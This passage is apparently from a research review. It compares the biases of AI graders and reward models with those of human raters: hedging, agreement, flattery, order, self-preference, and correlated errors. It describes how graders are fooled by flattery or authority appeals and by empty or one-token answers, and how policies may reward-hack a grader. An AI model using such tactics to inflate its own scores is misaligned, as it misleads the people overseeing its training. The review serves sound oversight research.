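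GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of correct answers written by GPT-4 when they were worded plainly, 91.2% when they were emphatic and 73.7% when they were hedged. Meta's small Llama 3 8B accepted 95.0% of the plain versions and 47.8% of the hedged ones. GPT-4 Turbo accepted slightly more of the hedged versions (88.5%) than the plain ones (86.5%).

Nine people took the same test on 100 of the answers, three for each version. Their accuracy was 87.3% on both plain and emphatic answers and 87.0% on hedged ones.

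The human figures combine correct and incorrect answers. Hedging tends to make a grader reject more of both, which lowers accuracy on the correct answers and raises it on the incorrect ones. Combining the AI graders' results in the same way gives a fairer comparison. Hedging then lowers GPT-4o's accuracy by about 10 points and Llama 3 8B's by about 26. The other three graders' accuracy changes by less than 3 points, and a test on 100 answers could easily miss a change that small in people. The contrast with people is therefore convincing for only two of the five graders.

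Most of the apparent conflict with the earlier human studies is explained by whether raters had a reference answer. Raters who have one only need to check whether two names or dates match, so tone is irrelevant and they seem to ignore expressions of doubt. Raters without one can't easily check a response and have to guess whether it is right, so they seem to count a phrase such as "I'm not sure" against it.

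The AI graders also had the reference answer, but the wording still affected how some of them graded. They may have taken some phrases literally. One hedged answer began with a disclaimer that it could not give a definitive answer and then gave one, which a strict grader could treat as a refusal.

A second test, given only to AI graders, was closer to ordinary preference labelling. The graders chose between a correct and an incorrect response to each of 823 instructions. When neither response was hedged or emphatic, GPT-4o picked the correct one 93.3% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 90.9% when only the correct response was emphatic and to 88.3% when only the correct response was hedged. Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 67.4% and 46.8%, respectively. The graders therefore favoured plain responses most, then emphatic ones, then hedged ones. The reward model in *Relying on the Unreliable*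 scored its sample openings in the same order.

An AI grader can penalize hedging enough to outweigh a large difference in ability. With Llama 3 70B as the grader, a stronger GPT model beat a weaker one 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after the researchers added expressions of doubt to the stronger model's answers. Training against such a grader would reward a policy for no longer expressing doubt.

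### Agreement

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested agreement, using 100 questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. GPT-4o wrote one reply that validated the user's view and mirrored the user's language, and another without that language.

People chose the agreeable reply about half the time, compared with roughly 75–85% for the three AI graders. With 100 pairs, the true human rate could be about ten points higher or lower, which is not enough to explain the difference.

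Agreeing with someone about modern art isn't a factual error, so the test measures a preference for validation more than a tolerance of false claims. GPT-4o both wrote the replies and served as one of the graders. Even so, these graders would have rewarded validation where a panel of paid raters was indifferent to it. However, the raters were judging replies to strangers' opinions, not to their own.

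### Flattery, authority and other appeals

A policy could also address the grader directly. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can You Trick the Grader?* using mathematics, where tone should not affect the mark. GPT-4o wrote deliberately flawed solutions to up to 100 questions from each of six benchmarks. The researchers then inserted seven kinds of appeal, including a claim that an expert had validated the solution, praise for the grader's expertise, and a reminder that the grader had approved of similar reasoning before. Fourteen AI graders marked the solutions from 0 to 5.

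The appeals affected every grader. The table covers four of them on six benchmarks, making 24 cases for each appeal. The average rise includes only the cases in which the score went up, so it overstates the typical effect.

| Appeal | Cases in which the score rose | Average rise in those cases |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with past judgments | 22 of 24 | 3.55% |
| Expert authority | 18 of 24 | 2.49% |
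| Effort that deserves a return | 23 of 24 | 2.34% |
| The grader's identity as a logical model | 20 of 24 | 2.33% |
| Majority opinion | 11 of 24 | 1.41% |
| Flattery | 16 of 24 | 1.21% |
| Pity | 7 of 24 | 0.89% |

These effects are consistent but small. Even the 3.55% rise adds only 0.13 of a point to a score of 3.6. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the flawed solutions averages between 3.9 and 4.4 out of 5 without any appeal, so overscoring errors was a bigger problem than the effect of the appeals, although some of those marks may have been fair partial credit. Small effects still matter in training, because a policy can add the same appeal to every answer. Hwang and colleagues found that combining appeals increased the effect, and that warning the graders in their instructions did not remove it.

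The experiment had no human graders. People might ignore praise that sways a model, or be moved by an appeal to pity that the model ignores. The experiment also used stock sentences, so it did not test graders against the kind of skilled persuasion that people faced in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, where a trained model included invented evidence in its argument.

### Newer graders

Many of the graders above are old by current standards. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured 12 biases in 18 graders, including several reasoning models, using the researchers' own benchmark, JudgeBiasBench. The researchers started with pairs of answers for which people had chosen the better one. To test biases of style, they had Gemini 2.0 Flash add the feature being tested to the worse answer and reduce it in the better one. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged the rewritten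 pairs, and the researchers dropped those on which it disagreed with the human choice.

The table gives the share of a grader's correct choices that became wrong after the rewriting. The rewriting added citations or references to the worse answer in the authority test, and flattery or agreement with the user in the sycophancy test.

| Grader | Length | Authority | Assertiveness | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
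| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 28.2% | 35.3% | 39.7% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 5.6% | 10.3% | 14.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 10.6% | 11.6% | 9.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% | 5.8% | 9.0% | 11.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 3.1% | 5.9% | 8.1% |

The newer models are much harder to mislead than GPT-3.5 Turbo, and length remains the most effective of these four features against all five.

These rates count changes in one direction only, and some choices would change regardless of the rewriting. Across all 12 biases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times, so its accuracy over 4,504 judgments fell by only about 2 points, compared with 5 for DeepSeek-R1 and 22 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. These net figures may understate the bias, because the filtering kept pairs on which a strong AI model could still identify the better answer. The benchmark also has no flip rates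 for people, so it can be used to rank AI graders but doesn't show whether the best of them does better than a human panel.

Wedgwood and colleagues compared people with more recent models. They collected 27,734 pairs of answers with human choices, removed questions with an objectively correct answer, and had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash choose between the same answers. Each model agreed with people on 68–70.5% of pairs and with the other two models on about 82%. Much of that difference could come from noise in single human votes, so agreement rates alone don't show that people and models have different tastes.

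To find specific differences, the researchers converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A small neural network then broke the difference between each pair of embeddings into a few recurring components, and GPT-5.1 described each component in words. Eighteen of the 32 descriptions passed a check on new pairs.

With length held fixed, all three models favoured answers about concrete structures and measurable processes over answers that accepted flexibility and uncertainty, while people leaned the other way. This difference concerns subject matter and attitude and is not a test of hedging, but it suggests that AI graders newer than GPT-4o still penalise uncertainty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 were also about six points less favourable than people to answers that fulfilled inappropriate or harmful requests instead of refusing, which many developers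 would consider an improvement.

The same study reports that GPT-5.1 prefers longer and more formal academic advice than Reddit users do. That result needs checking, because GPT-5.1 agreed with the Reddit preferences in the academic and legal data only about 30% of the time, far below the 50% expected by chance. Either its preferences are nearly the reverse of those users' preferences, or there was a problem with the labels. Singhal and colleagues found that upvotes on technical questions favoured longer answers.

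### Inheritance or coincidence?

AI graders could share a human bias because they learned it from people. A general-purpose model that learned from human preferences to write long, plainly worded answers may also favour such answers when it grades. A reward model could learn the bias more directly, because it trains on the human choices themselves.

An AI grader could also develop the same bias without inheriting it from human raters. It could learn the bias from pretraining text, where longer and better-formatted documents may often be more careful. Instructing the grader to reward detail can create such a preference too. Better human labels would help with an inherited bias but might do little about one that came from pretraining or instructions.

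A small amount of biased data can create a bias in a reward model. Zhang and colleagues trained one on preference data from which they had removed every example with a list, and it chose lists 51% of the time. When they added pairs in which the list always won, making up 0.7% of the data, the rate rose to 77.5%. For bold text, the same share of such pairs raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%.

Training data can contain such imbalances even if nobody adds them deliberately. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the data used to train their four reward models, treating the labels as human choices. When only one answer used jargon, the labels favored that answer 54.4% of the time. In the controlled test, the reward models chose the jargon-heavy version 47.5% of the time, while people chose it 20.9% of the time. The reward models may have learned from the slight imbalance in the labels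 to tolerate jargon that people dislike when the answers are otherwise alike.

Inheritance explains other results less well. The reward model that saw no examples of bold text still chose it 57.5% of the time, although on 200 pairs that is barely distinguishable from chance. It also began as an instruction-tuned model that already used a lot of bold text, so the preference may come from earlier training. This is weak evidence, because models don't always grade text the way they write it. *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (2024) found that language models came closer to human preferences when they evaluated text than when they generated it. *Under the Surface* (2024) found that GPT-3's choices, unlike human choices, followed scores computed from word lists.

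Of the three preferences, the one for agreement is the hardest to explain as inherited from human raters alone. The reward models trained directly on preference data chose agreeable replies slightly less often than people did, while the general-purpose AI graders chose them far more often. If the bias came only from human preferences, the reward models should have shown it at least as clearly as the graders did. However, the developers of the general-purpose models may have used other preference data, including ratings from users.

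Retraining can remove a bias whatever its origin, so removing one this way doesn't show where it came from. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature was always the rejected one. This reduced how often the reward models chose padded answers by about 15 points, answers with jargon by 26 and vague answers by 30.

A more telling experiment would test the same model as a grader immediately before and after it learns from human preferences. A bias inherited from people should appear or grow at that step. Researchers could also train copies of one model on labels from groups of raters with different measured biases, then check whether each copy takes on its group's bias and makes errors on the same pairs as that group. The planted lists are an artificial version of this, with invented labels instead of real raters. None of these studies traced a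 bias in a commercial AI grader back to the people whose preferences helped train it.

The table below brings the measurements together. Sizes are comparable across a row only where people and AI graders judged the same answers.

| Bias | People | AI graders | Same answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer correct answer over one half as long | For: expected score of 67–68% | For, more strongly: 82% (Claude-1), 90% (GPT-4) | Yes; experts judged a sample |
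| Padding | Against: chose it 33.7% of the time | Reward models for: 60.1%; general-purpose graders also diverged from people | Yes |
| Lists | For: about as often as reward models | Reward models for: 89.5% | Yes |
| Bold text | Mildly for: in 7.6% of winners, 4.5% of losers | Strongly for: GPT-4 Turbo chose it 89.5% of the time | No |
| Doubt, with a reference answer | None detected: accuracy down 0.3 points | Against: accuracy down about 10 points (GPT-4o) and 26 (Llama 3 8B); under 3 points either way for three others | Yes; people judged a sample |
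| Doubt, without a reference answer | Against: chose hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones | Against: accuracy down 5 points (GPT-4o) and 30 (Llama 3 8B) when only the correct answer hedged | No |
| Emphatic wording | No special liking in preference data, but fewer errors reported in assertive text | Slightly against: accuracy down 2.4 points (GPT-4o) when only the correct answer was emphatic | No |
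| Agreement with the user's opinion | None detected: about 50% | For: roughly 75–85% | Yes |
| Claimed expert authority | Gap: no matching test | For: raised scores in 18 of 24 cases, by 2.49% on average in those cases | Gap |
| Flattery of the grader | Gap: no matching test | Weakly for: raised scores in 16 of 24 cases, by 1.21% on average in those cases | Gap |
| Arguments from a policy trained to persuade | For: false positives up about 24 points on reading, in a disputed experiment | Gap: no matching test | Gap |

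## Which errors do AI graders make that human raters do not?

Length, confidence and agreement can sway people as well as AI graders. Researchers have found four other errors that seem more specific to AI graders. An AI grader may change its verdict when two answers swap places, favour text it wrote itself, accept an answer with no content, or repeat the mistakes of other AI graders. These errors are new only if people don't make them too, and few researchers have tested both people and AI graders on the same answers.

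### The order of the answers

To test for order effects, researchers ask a grader to choose between two answers, then swap their order and ask again. A grader that judges only content should choose the same answer both times. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) ran this test with 194 prompts on four model families from 2024: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Swapping the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of cases. The rate ranged from 42.1% for Qwen to 78.8% for Gemma.

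A grader that is unsure about the content would also contradict itself sometimes, but no more than half the time on average. If it picks one answer with probability p in either order, its two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which peaks at 50%. If a grader instead ignores the content and picks whichever answer comes first with probability q, its verdicts differ when it picks the same position twice, which has probability q² + (1 − q)². That is above 50% unless q is exactly one half. Gemma's 78.8% corresponds to a q of about 0.88, so it was mostly choosing the first answer. The rates for Llama and Qwen are below 50%, so they could reflect uncertainty about the content or a milder preference for one position.

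Order effects are much weaker in some recent graders. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, counted how many verdicts changed when they swapped the order of the answers, then subtracted the number that changed when they sent the same prompt again. Among older graders, the difference was 37 per 100 verdicts for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o. It was at most 6 for five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

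Other recent tests are less reassuring. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far one position's share of wins strayed from one half. The gap was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for the small Qwen 3 8B, for which one position won about 69% of the time. GPT-5.4's gap did not fall below 0.05. Yet in *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares answers containing advertising, GPT-5.4 was the only one of eight judges with no detectable order preference in either condition. A grader that ignores order on one kind of answer therefore may not ignore it on another. The favored position also varies. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 pairs of summaries. It chose the later summary in both orders for 794 pairs and the earlier summary in both orders for one.

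Order bias can also return when developers make a grader cheaper. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. All eight showed order bias despite instructions to ignore order. Some were versions of Qwen3.8-27B, which had shown little order bias as an ordinary grader. The experiment could not separate the effects of the extra training, the new format and the missing explanation.

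The usual remedy for position bias is to grade both orders and average the results, which cancels out a constant preference for one position. Lee and colleagues did this when they labelled data for RLAIF. The method doubles the number of comparisons the grader must make, and in Lukassen and colleagues' test it changed the typed decision models' accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points. If the grader gives only verdicts, averaging can also discard information, because a pair becomes a tie when the two verdicts conflict, even if the grader slightly preferred one answer. Averaging probabilities preserves more of that information. For example, an answer that gets 0.9 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second averages 0.6, which is a weak preference rather than a tie.

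AI graders show order effects even when they score with a rubric, because the rubric itself has an order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared AI judges' rankings under a fixed rubric layout with their rankings under a balanced set of layouts. The top-ranked answer differed in 21–38% of cases even for the least biased judge, GPT-OSS-120B.

Order effects matter less in training than one might expect from these numbers. The developer decides which answer comes first, so a policy can't earn reward by exploiting the grader's preference for a position. If the developer randomizes the order, the errors weaken the training signal much as random human errors do.

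People show order effects too. *DIAL* (2026) cites a 1977 statistical model of order effects in paired comparisons. Neither Awuni and colleagues nor Lukassen and colleagues measured how often people reverse themselves on the same pairs, so their results don't show that people are more consistent than AI graders.

### Self-preference

Self-preference is an AI grader's tendency to favour its own answers or those of related models. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) reported it in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, using tasks such as news summarization. Models that were better at recognizing their own text also favoured it more strongly. Wataoka and colleagues offered a different explanation the same year. They suggested that graders favour text they find predictable, which usually includes their own.

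A judge's bias toward its own model family is hard to measure because a strong model's answers often deserve to win. Awuni and colleagues first compared each judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for other families' answers. By this measure, Qwen looked heavily biased (16 points) and Yi looked neutral (−0.4 points), largely because the whole panel of judges rated Qwen's answers highly and Yi's poorly.

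AI judges can favour answers from models in their own family. In one experiment, four judges from different families compared the same answers. Yi gave its family's answers 49.7% of the available support, while the other three judges gave them 42.1%. All four families showed the effect, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, although no judge graded its own text, only text from other models in its family. Adjusting for human verdicts on a subset of the pairs did not shrink the effect. Adjusting for how predictable the judge found each answer cut the estimate by 61%. This fits the explanation that judges favour familiar text but doesn't prove it, since better answers might also be more predictable.

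Difficult questions can also make a judge appear to prefer its own answers when it doesn't. A model that gets a question wrong may accept its own wrong answer simply because it doesn't know better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares a judge's support for its own wrong answer with its support for a wrong answer from a similarly capable model, and counts only the excess as self-preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites that paper as attributing roughly 90% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty about quality.

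Chae and colleagues tried to remove writing style as a factor. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each made 30 sets of story constraints by choosing 20 items per set from a list of 200 one-sentence constraints. The same models then scored all 300 sets from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made each one. Seven of the ten gave their own sets higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap (1.09 points), but nearly every other judge also rated its sets highly.

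After controlling for set quality and judge severity, Chae and colleagues estimated a self-preference of 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they dropped two judges that gave almost everything one of two adjacent scores. Self-preference was also not significant in another analysis that kept all ten judges and let the effect differ between them.

This result doesn't rule out self-preference by AI graders in ordinary use. The models chose from ready-written constraints, so the sets contained none of the models' own phrasing or formatting, which a grader might find familiar. A simple classifier could identify which model had chosen a set 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance, but the judges did not seem to respond to the patterns in those choices.

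With ordinary text, the effect is still large in models of 2026. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who had written them. The measure of bias was

average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

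All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The difference was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for Qwen3.8-27B. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competitors, but the other judges also ranked them first, and its bias was only 0.97 places. Removing the grading criteria left the average almost unchanged. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was about half as large.

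The physicians' review of these answers is incomplete, so the experiment can't show which ranking is right. But the judges can't all have ranked their own answers correctly. The ranks of eight answers average 4.5, and a gap of 1.22 means that the judges gave their own answers an average rank of about 3.4, roughly one place too high whatever the true order.

Telling an AI grader who wrote an answer has mixed effects. Chae and colleagues paired story sets that a judge had scored almost equally, then labelled each set as "your own selection" or as the work of another language model. Judges scored a set 0.43 points higher when it was labelled as their own, whoever had chosen it, and all ten judges showed this pattern. In a repeat with research proposals, the label raised the overall score by about 0.2 on a 10-point scale but lowered the feasibility score. In Ansari and colleagues' test, however,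 showing the models' names slightly reduced self-preference, by 0.09 places. A list of eight product names is a weaker cue than the words "your own", and a model may not know which name is its own. In either case, hiding names leaves most of the bias in place for ordinary text, because the bias comes mainly from the text itself.

An AI grader can judge its own work differently from how people judge it. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) collected feedback on 90 student answers from an introductory programming course. OpenAI's o1 wrote 90 pieces of feedback and nine teaching assistants wrote 270. Three researchers and o1 then scored all 360 pieces out of 10 without knowing who had written them.

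The researchers preferred o1's feedback on average, giving it 8.50 against about 7.9 for the assistants' feedback. But o1 scored its own feedback higher than the researchers did, and the assistants' feedback lower. It also missed differences between assistants, rating two of them roughly equal when the researchers gave one 9.63 and the other 7.03.

That experiment used one AI grader and one AI writer, so it can't distinguish self-preference from a preference for model-written text in general. The researchers had also practised together in applying the criteria, while o1 had not. Pairs of researchers agreed more closely (0.55–0.58) than researchers did with o1 (0.31–0.41), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

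This evidence doesn't show that people are free of self-preference, because the teaching assistants never graded their own feedback and the researchers had written none of it. People may also react to labels. Chae and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Sun and colleagues whose title describes reliance on labels as a heuristic that humans and LLM judges share. The difference is mostly in whose text is being graded. Paid raters usually judge someone else's text, whereas a developer can easily use the same model, or a closely related one, as both writer and grader.

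When the grader and the policy start as the same model, a preference for predictable text would favour some of the policy's answers over others, so the policy could gain reward by writing text that is more predictable to the grader. A uniform bonus for the model's own text would not create this incentive, because it would raise the score of every answer equally.

### Answers with no content

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested a "null model", a program that answers every question with the same irrelevant text, designed to interfere with the grader's task. The grader, a version of GPT-4, scored this text as a good answer. The null model had a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto, another benchmark with an AI grader, and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

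A deliberate attack shows what a grader will accept, but not whether a policy would stumble on it. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a simpler failure. Graders were given a question, the correct answer and a response containing only something like a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase. Across ten such responses and five sets of reasoning questions, false-positive rates reached 80%. General-purpose models and graders built to check answers were both vulnerable. Because these responses are short and ordinary, a policy can find them during training.

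Training the grader can reduce this failure. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 examples to a grader's training data, each containing only the opening sentence of a solution and labeled as wrong. The resulting grader accepted almost none of the test responses. This shows that developers can remove a known failure of this kind, but not that the grader would reject every other empty answer.

Evidence on newer graders is patchier. Ansari and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which some clinical graders gave long responses high scores even when the responses were paired with unrelated questions. But graders can react strongly to damaged content. When Lukassen and colleagues tested graders on answers with deliberately broken reasoning, the median typed decision model lowered its probability for the broken answer by 0.83. None of their twelve tests used an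 empty or irrelevant answer, so they don't show whether ordinary 2026 graders still accept one.

Accepting empty answers is the clearest case of an error that AI graders add. A person who reads a lone punctuation mark where a solution should be will reject it, though this claim rests on common sense rather than a matched experiment. A rater who isn't reading might accept such an answer, but would accept good and bad answers alike, which gives the policy no particular incentive to produce empty ones.

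### Errors that graders share

Adding a second grader helps most when it catches mistakes that the first one misses. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges often missed the same things. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, where 0 would mean that their errors were unrelated and 1 that they always erred together. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

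effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. For nine judges this gives 9 / 4.13, or 2.18. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, 5.1% of the test. If their errors had been independent, that should have happened less than once.

Language models often make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked randomly among the three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models also made similar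 errors even when they shared neither.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a related conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so they measured

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is what two models of that accuracy would show if their errors were independent. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. More capable models also tended to make more similar mistakes.

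Graders of different designs can also make errors on the same prompts. Lukassen and colleagues added an irrelevant cue, such as an emotional tone, to answers and estimated how much each prompt contributed to the resulting changes of verdict. The estimates for typed decision models and ordinary graders of 2026 correlated at 0.95. Some of the rewritten answers may have become worse in other ways, which would make a changed verdict reasonable. Checking this would require human judgments of the same answers.

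An AI grader can also favour a model trained on the grader's own output. In *Preference Leakage* (2025), Li, Sun and colleagues trained student models on text written by one AI model, then had that model and an unrelated one judge the students. Their leakage score measures how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. The score ranged from about zero to nearly 28%, depending on the pair of judges. A developer who uses the same model, or closely related ones, to generate training examples and grade the results may therefore overestimate the improvement. Researchers on an OpenAI project similarly warned against testing a model with the human labellers who had trained it.

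A second grader adds less when its errors are correlated with the first grader's. Suppose that two graders each accept a wrong answer with probability e = 10%, that their errors have correlation r, and that a developer rewards an answer only if both accept it. A wrong answer is then rewarded with probability e² + r × e(1 − e).

| Correlation between the graders' errors | Wrong answers that both accept |
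|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.0% |
| 0.161 (least similar pair in the nine-judge panel) | 2.4% |
| 0.391 (average pair) | 4.5% |
| 0.603 (most similar pair) | 6.4% |

These figures are illustrative because they apply correlations from one labelling task to a different decision. They also describe a fixed set of answers, whereas training can move the policy towards wrong answers that both graders accept.

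A second person may help more than a second AI grader because AI models often learn from overlapping text, undergo similar post-training and sometimes train on one another's output. People bring different knowledge and experience, but their errors are not independent either. In the data from Stiennon and colleagues, a majority vote of three raters helped less than it would have if they had erred independently. This implies a correlation of very roughly 0.2 to 0.4, depending on how one assumes the raters shared their errors. That range reaches the average for the nine AI judges, though the tasks differ and the researchers' own verdicts were not always right. We therefore can't assume that any two people beat any two models.

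A second AI grader is most useful when it is accurate and its mistakes differ from the first one's. Choosing another company's model is a reasonable start, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this may not be enough for the strongest models. The mix of model families on a panel also matters, since Awuni and colleagues found that 18.5% of outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel when a judge shared a family with one of the candidates.

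Giving the second grader different evidence may help more than using a different model. A program that runs the code, or a grader that has the source document the first one lacked, can catch errors that rereading the answer would not reveal. A person with the time and knowledge to check can do the same. The lower agreement between people and o1 in Chen and colleagues' study suggests that a person and a model might share fewer mistakes, but a model can also disagree with people because it is a worse grader. To tell which is true, a developer needs to count how often both graders misjudge the same answers, using answers whose quality is already known.

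## How do models trained on AI labels compare with models trained on human labels?

When people judge the finished models, training on AI labels usually does about as well as training on human labels, or slightly worse. It did better in one test of harmlessness. With either kind of label, the models learned to write longer answers.

Most of the errors described so far came from tests on fixed answers. Training models on the labels is a more direct test. Researchers can keep the prompts, answer pairs and starting model the same, change only who labels the pairs, and compare the resulting policies. But the judge in that comparison may share one labeller's preferences, so an AI judge may favour the policy trained on AI labels, and human judges may favour the one trained on human labels.

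### A tie among human judges

Lee and colleagues compared models trained on AI labels with models trained on human labels on three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful replies and giving harmless replies. Constitutional AI had earlier combined the two kinds of labels without comparing them. People had already labelled the pairs of answers, and Google's PaLM 2 Large labelled the same pairs. The team trained reward models on each set of labels, then used them to train copies of a much smaller model, PaLM 2 Extra Small. Three human raters per prompt ranked the trained models' answers.

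The table shows how often they preferred the first policy to the second. The baseline is the small model before reinforcement learning. The adjusted figures correct for length.

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, adjusted | Helpful replies | Helpful replies, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels against baseline | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human labels against baseline | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
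| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

Before the adjustment for length, neither head-to-head comparison between policies trained on AI labels and human labels differed significantly from an even split. The adjustment, which Lee and colleagues call imperfect, removed more than half of each policy's lead over the baseline on summaries. The baseline's summaries averaged 132 characters, compared with 161 after training on human labels and 164 after training on AI labels. Replacing the human raters therefore left the incentive to write longer summaries almost unchanged.

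Raters judged 64% of the baseline's replies harmless, compared with 76% for the policy trained on human labels and 88% for the policy trained on AI labels. Length doesn't explain the AI-label policy's lead over the human-label policy, which was 91% to 78% after adjusting for length. But a refusal can count as harmless, and the measure ignores usefulness, so the policy trained on AI labels may have been more cautious. The human labels may also have been inconsistent, since a reward model trained on them predicted only 72.1% of further human choices between two replies.

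The AI labels produced these results even though reward models trained on them were worse at predicting human choices than those trained on human labels, by 2 to 8 percentage points across all three tasks. Lee and colleagues also compared two prompts for the AI labeller of summaries. The prompt that led to the more accurate reward model (77.9% against 74.2%) led to the worse policy. A grader's agreement with human labels is therefore a weak guide to the quality of the policy it trains.

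The two conditions were not perfectly matched. The AI labels could record mild preferences, while the human labels recorded only which answer won. An AI model also helped choose the final version of every policy, including the one trained on human labels. For each policy, the researchers chose among four high-reward versions using a language model's win-rate estimates and their own reading of about a dozen answers.

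### Invention and fluency

Lee and colleagues also compared summaries from the two policies side by side. The policy trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details where the other did not. One of its summaries gave the author's age as 20, which was neither stated nor implied in the post. The policy trained on AI labels sometimes wrote less fluently, using run-on sentences or ending with a question that was not in the post.

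This pattern may not be real, because the differences were not statistically significant when raters scored 70 pairs for accuracy, coverage and coherence without knowing which policy had written which summary. It is, though, what one would expect if people rewarded fluent writing and missed errors that take effort to check.

Both policies also often ended their summaries with stray full stops or spaces. The researchers suspected reward hacking and removed these characters before showing the summaries to raters. This helped raters concentrate on the content, but it also means the win rates don't account for the stray endings.

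### Noise in the labels

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, examined what happens when training continues for longer. They started with LLaMA 7B, a small model from Meta, and taught it to follow instructions from 10,000 examples. It then wrote pairs of answers to another 10,000 instructions. The pairs received labels from three sources:

- crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks
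- a pool of 13 AI graders, built from three OpenAI models with different prompts, with 25% of the labels deliberately flipped
- a single GPT-4 grader that used one prompt and no added noise

The researchers trained a reward model on each set of labels, then trained policies to earn higher and higher rewards from it. With human labels and with the noisy AI labels, the policies improved at first and then got worse. With labels from the single GPT-4 grader, they kept improving.

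The flipped labels show how noise could cause the decline. If the AI graders would prefer answer A with probability p, then after flipping a quarter of the labels

P(label favours A) = 0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5p

An answer that would have won 90% of the time now wins 70%, and one that would have won 60% now wins 55%. Every margin over 50% is half as large, so a reward model needs at least four times as many comparisons to distinguish it from chance equally well.

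A reward model trained on too few comparisons may learn coincidences. If answers containing a certain phrase happened to win more often in the training data, the reward model may give that phrase a high score, and the policy can exploit it. Random labeling errors cancel out only when there is enough data, so in a small dataset they can become systematic errors in the reward model.

Noise was the main cause of the decline in the simulation. A single GPT-4 grader produced a decline when labels were flipped, but the pool of 13 graders produced none without flipping. This doesn't prove that noise caused the decline with human labels, since Dubois and colleagues chose to flip 25% of labels because that was the lowest rate they tried that made policies get worse. A rate of 17.5% did not.

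### Who judged the AlpacaFarm models

Crowdworkers, the AI pool and GPT-4 each judged the policies trained on their own labels. No labels were flipped when the AI pool judged.

This arrangement can reveal errors caused by noise but not by a consistent bias. If a reward model has learned a coincidence from noisy labels, the coincidence probably won't recur when the same people judge new answers, so the win rate of a policy that exploits it will fall. If GPT-4 consistently favours some style, it will also favour that style in the evaluation and keep pushing the win rate up. The win rate didn't decline with GPT-4, which could therefore mean either that its labels were better or that the policies had learned to exploit its biases. The second possibility deserves to be taken seriously because *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found in preliminary experiments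 that policies trained with AI judges tended to write outputs designed to obtain high scores.

Dubois and colleagues had crowdworkers compare answers from two policies, one trained on AI labels and one on human labels, with answers from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model. The table shows how often the crowdworkers preferred each policy's answers.

| Policy | Win rate with human judges |
|---|---|
| Trained on human labels | 55% |
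| Trained on labels from the single GPT-4 grader | 50% |
| Before reinforcement learning | 44% |
| Trained on the noisy AI labels | 43% |

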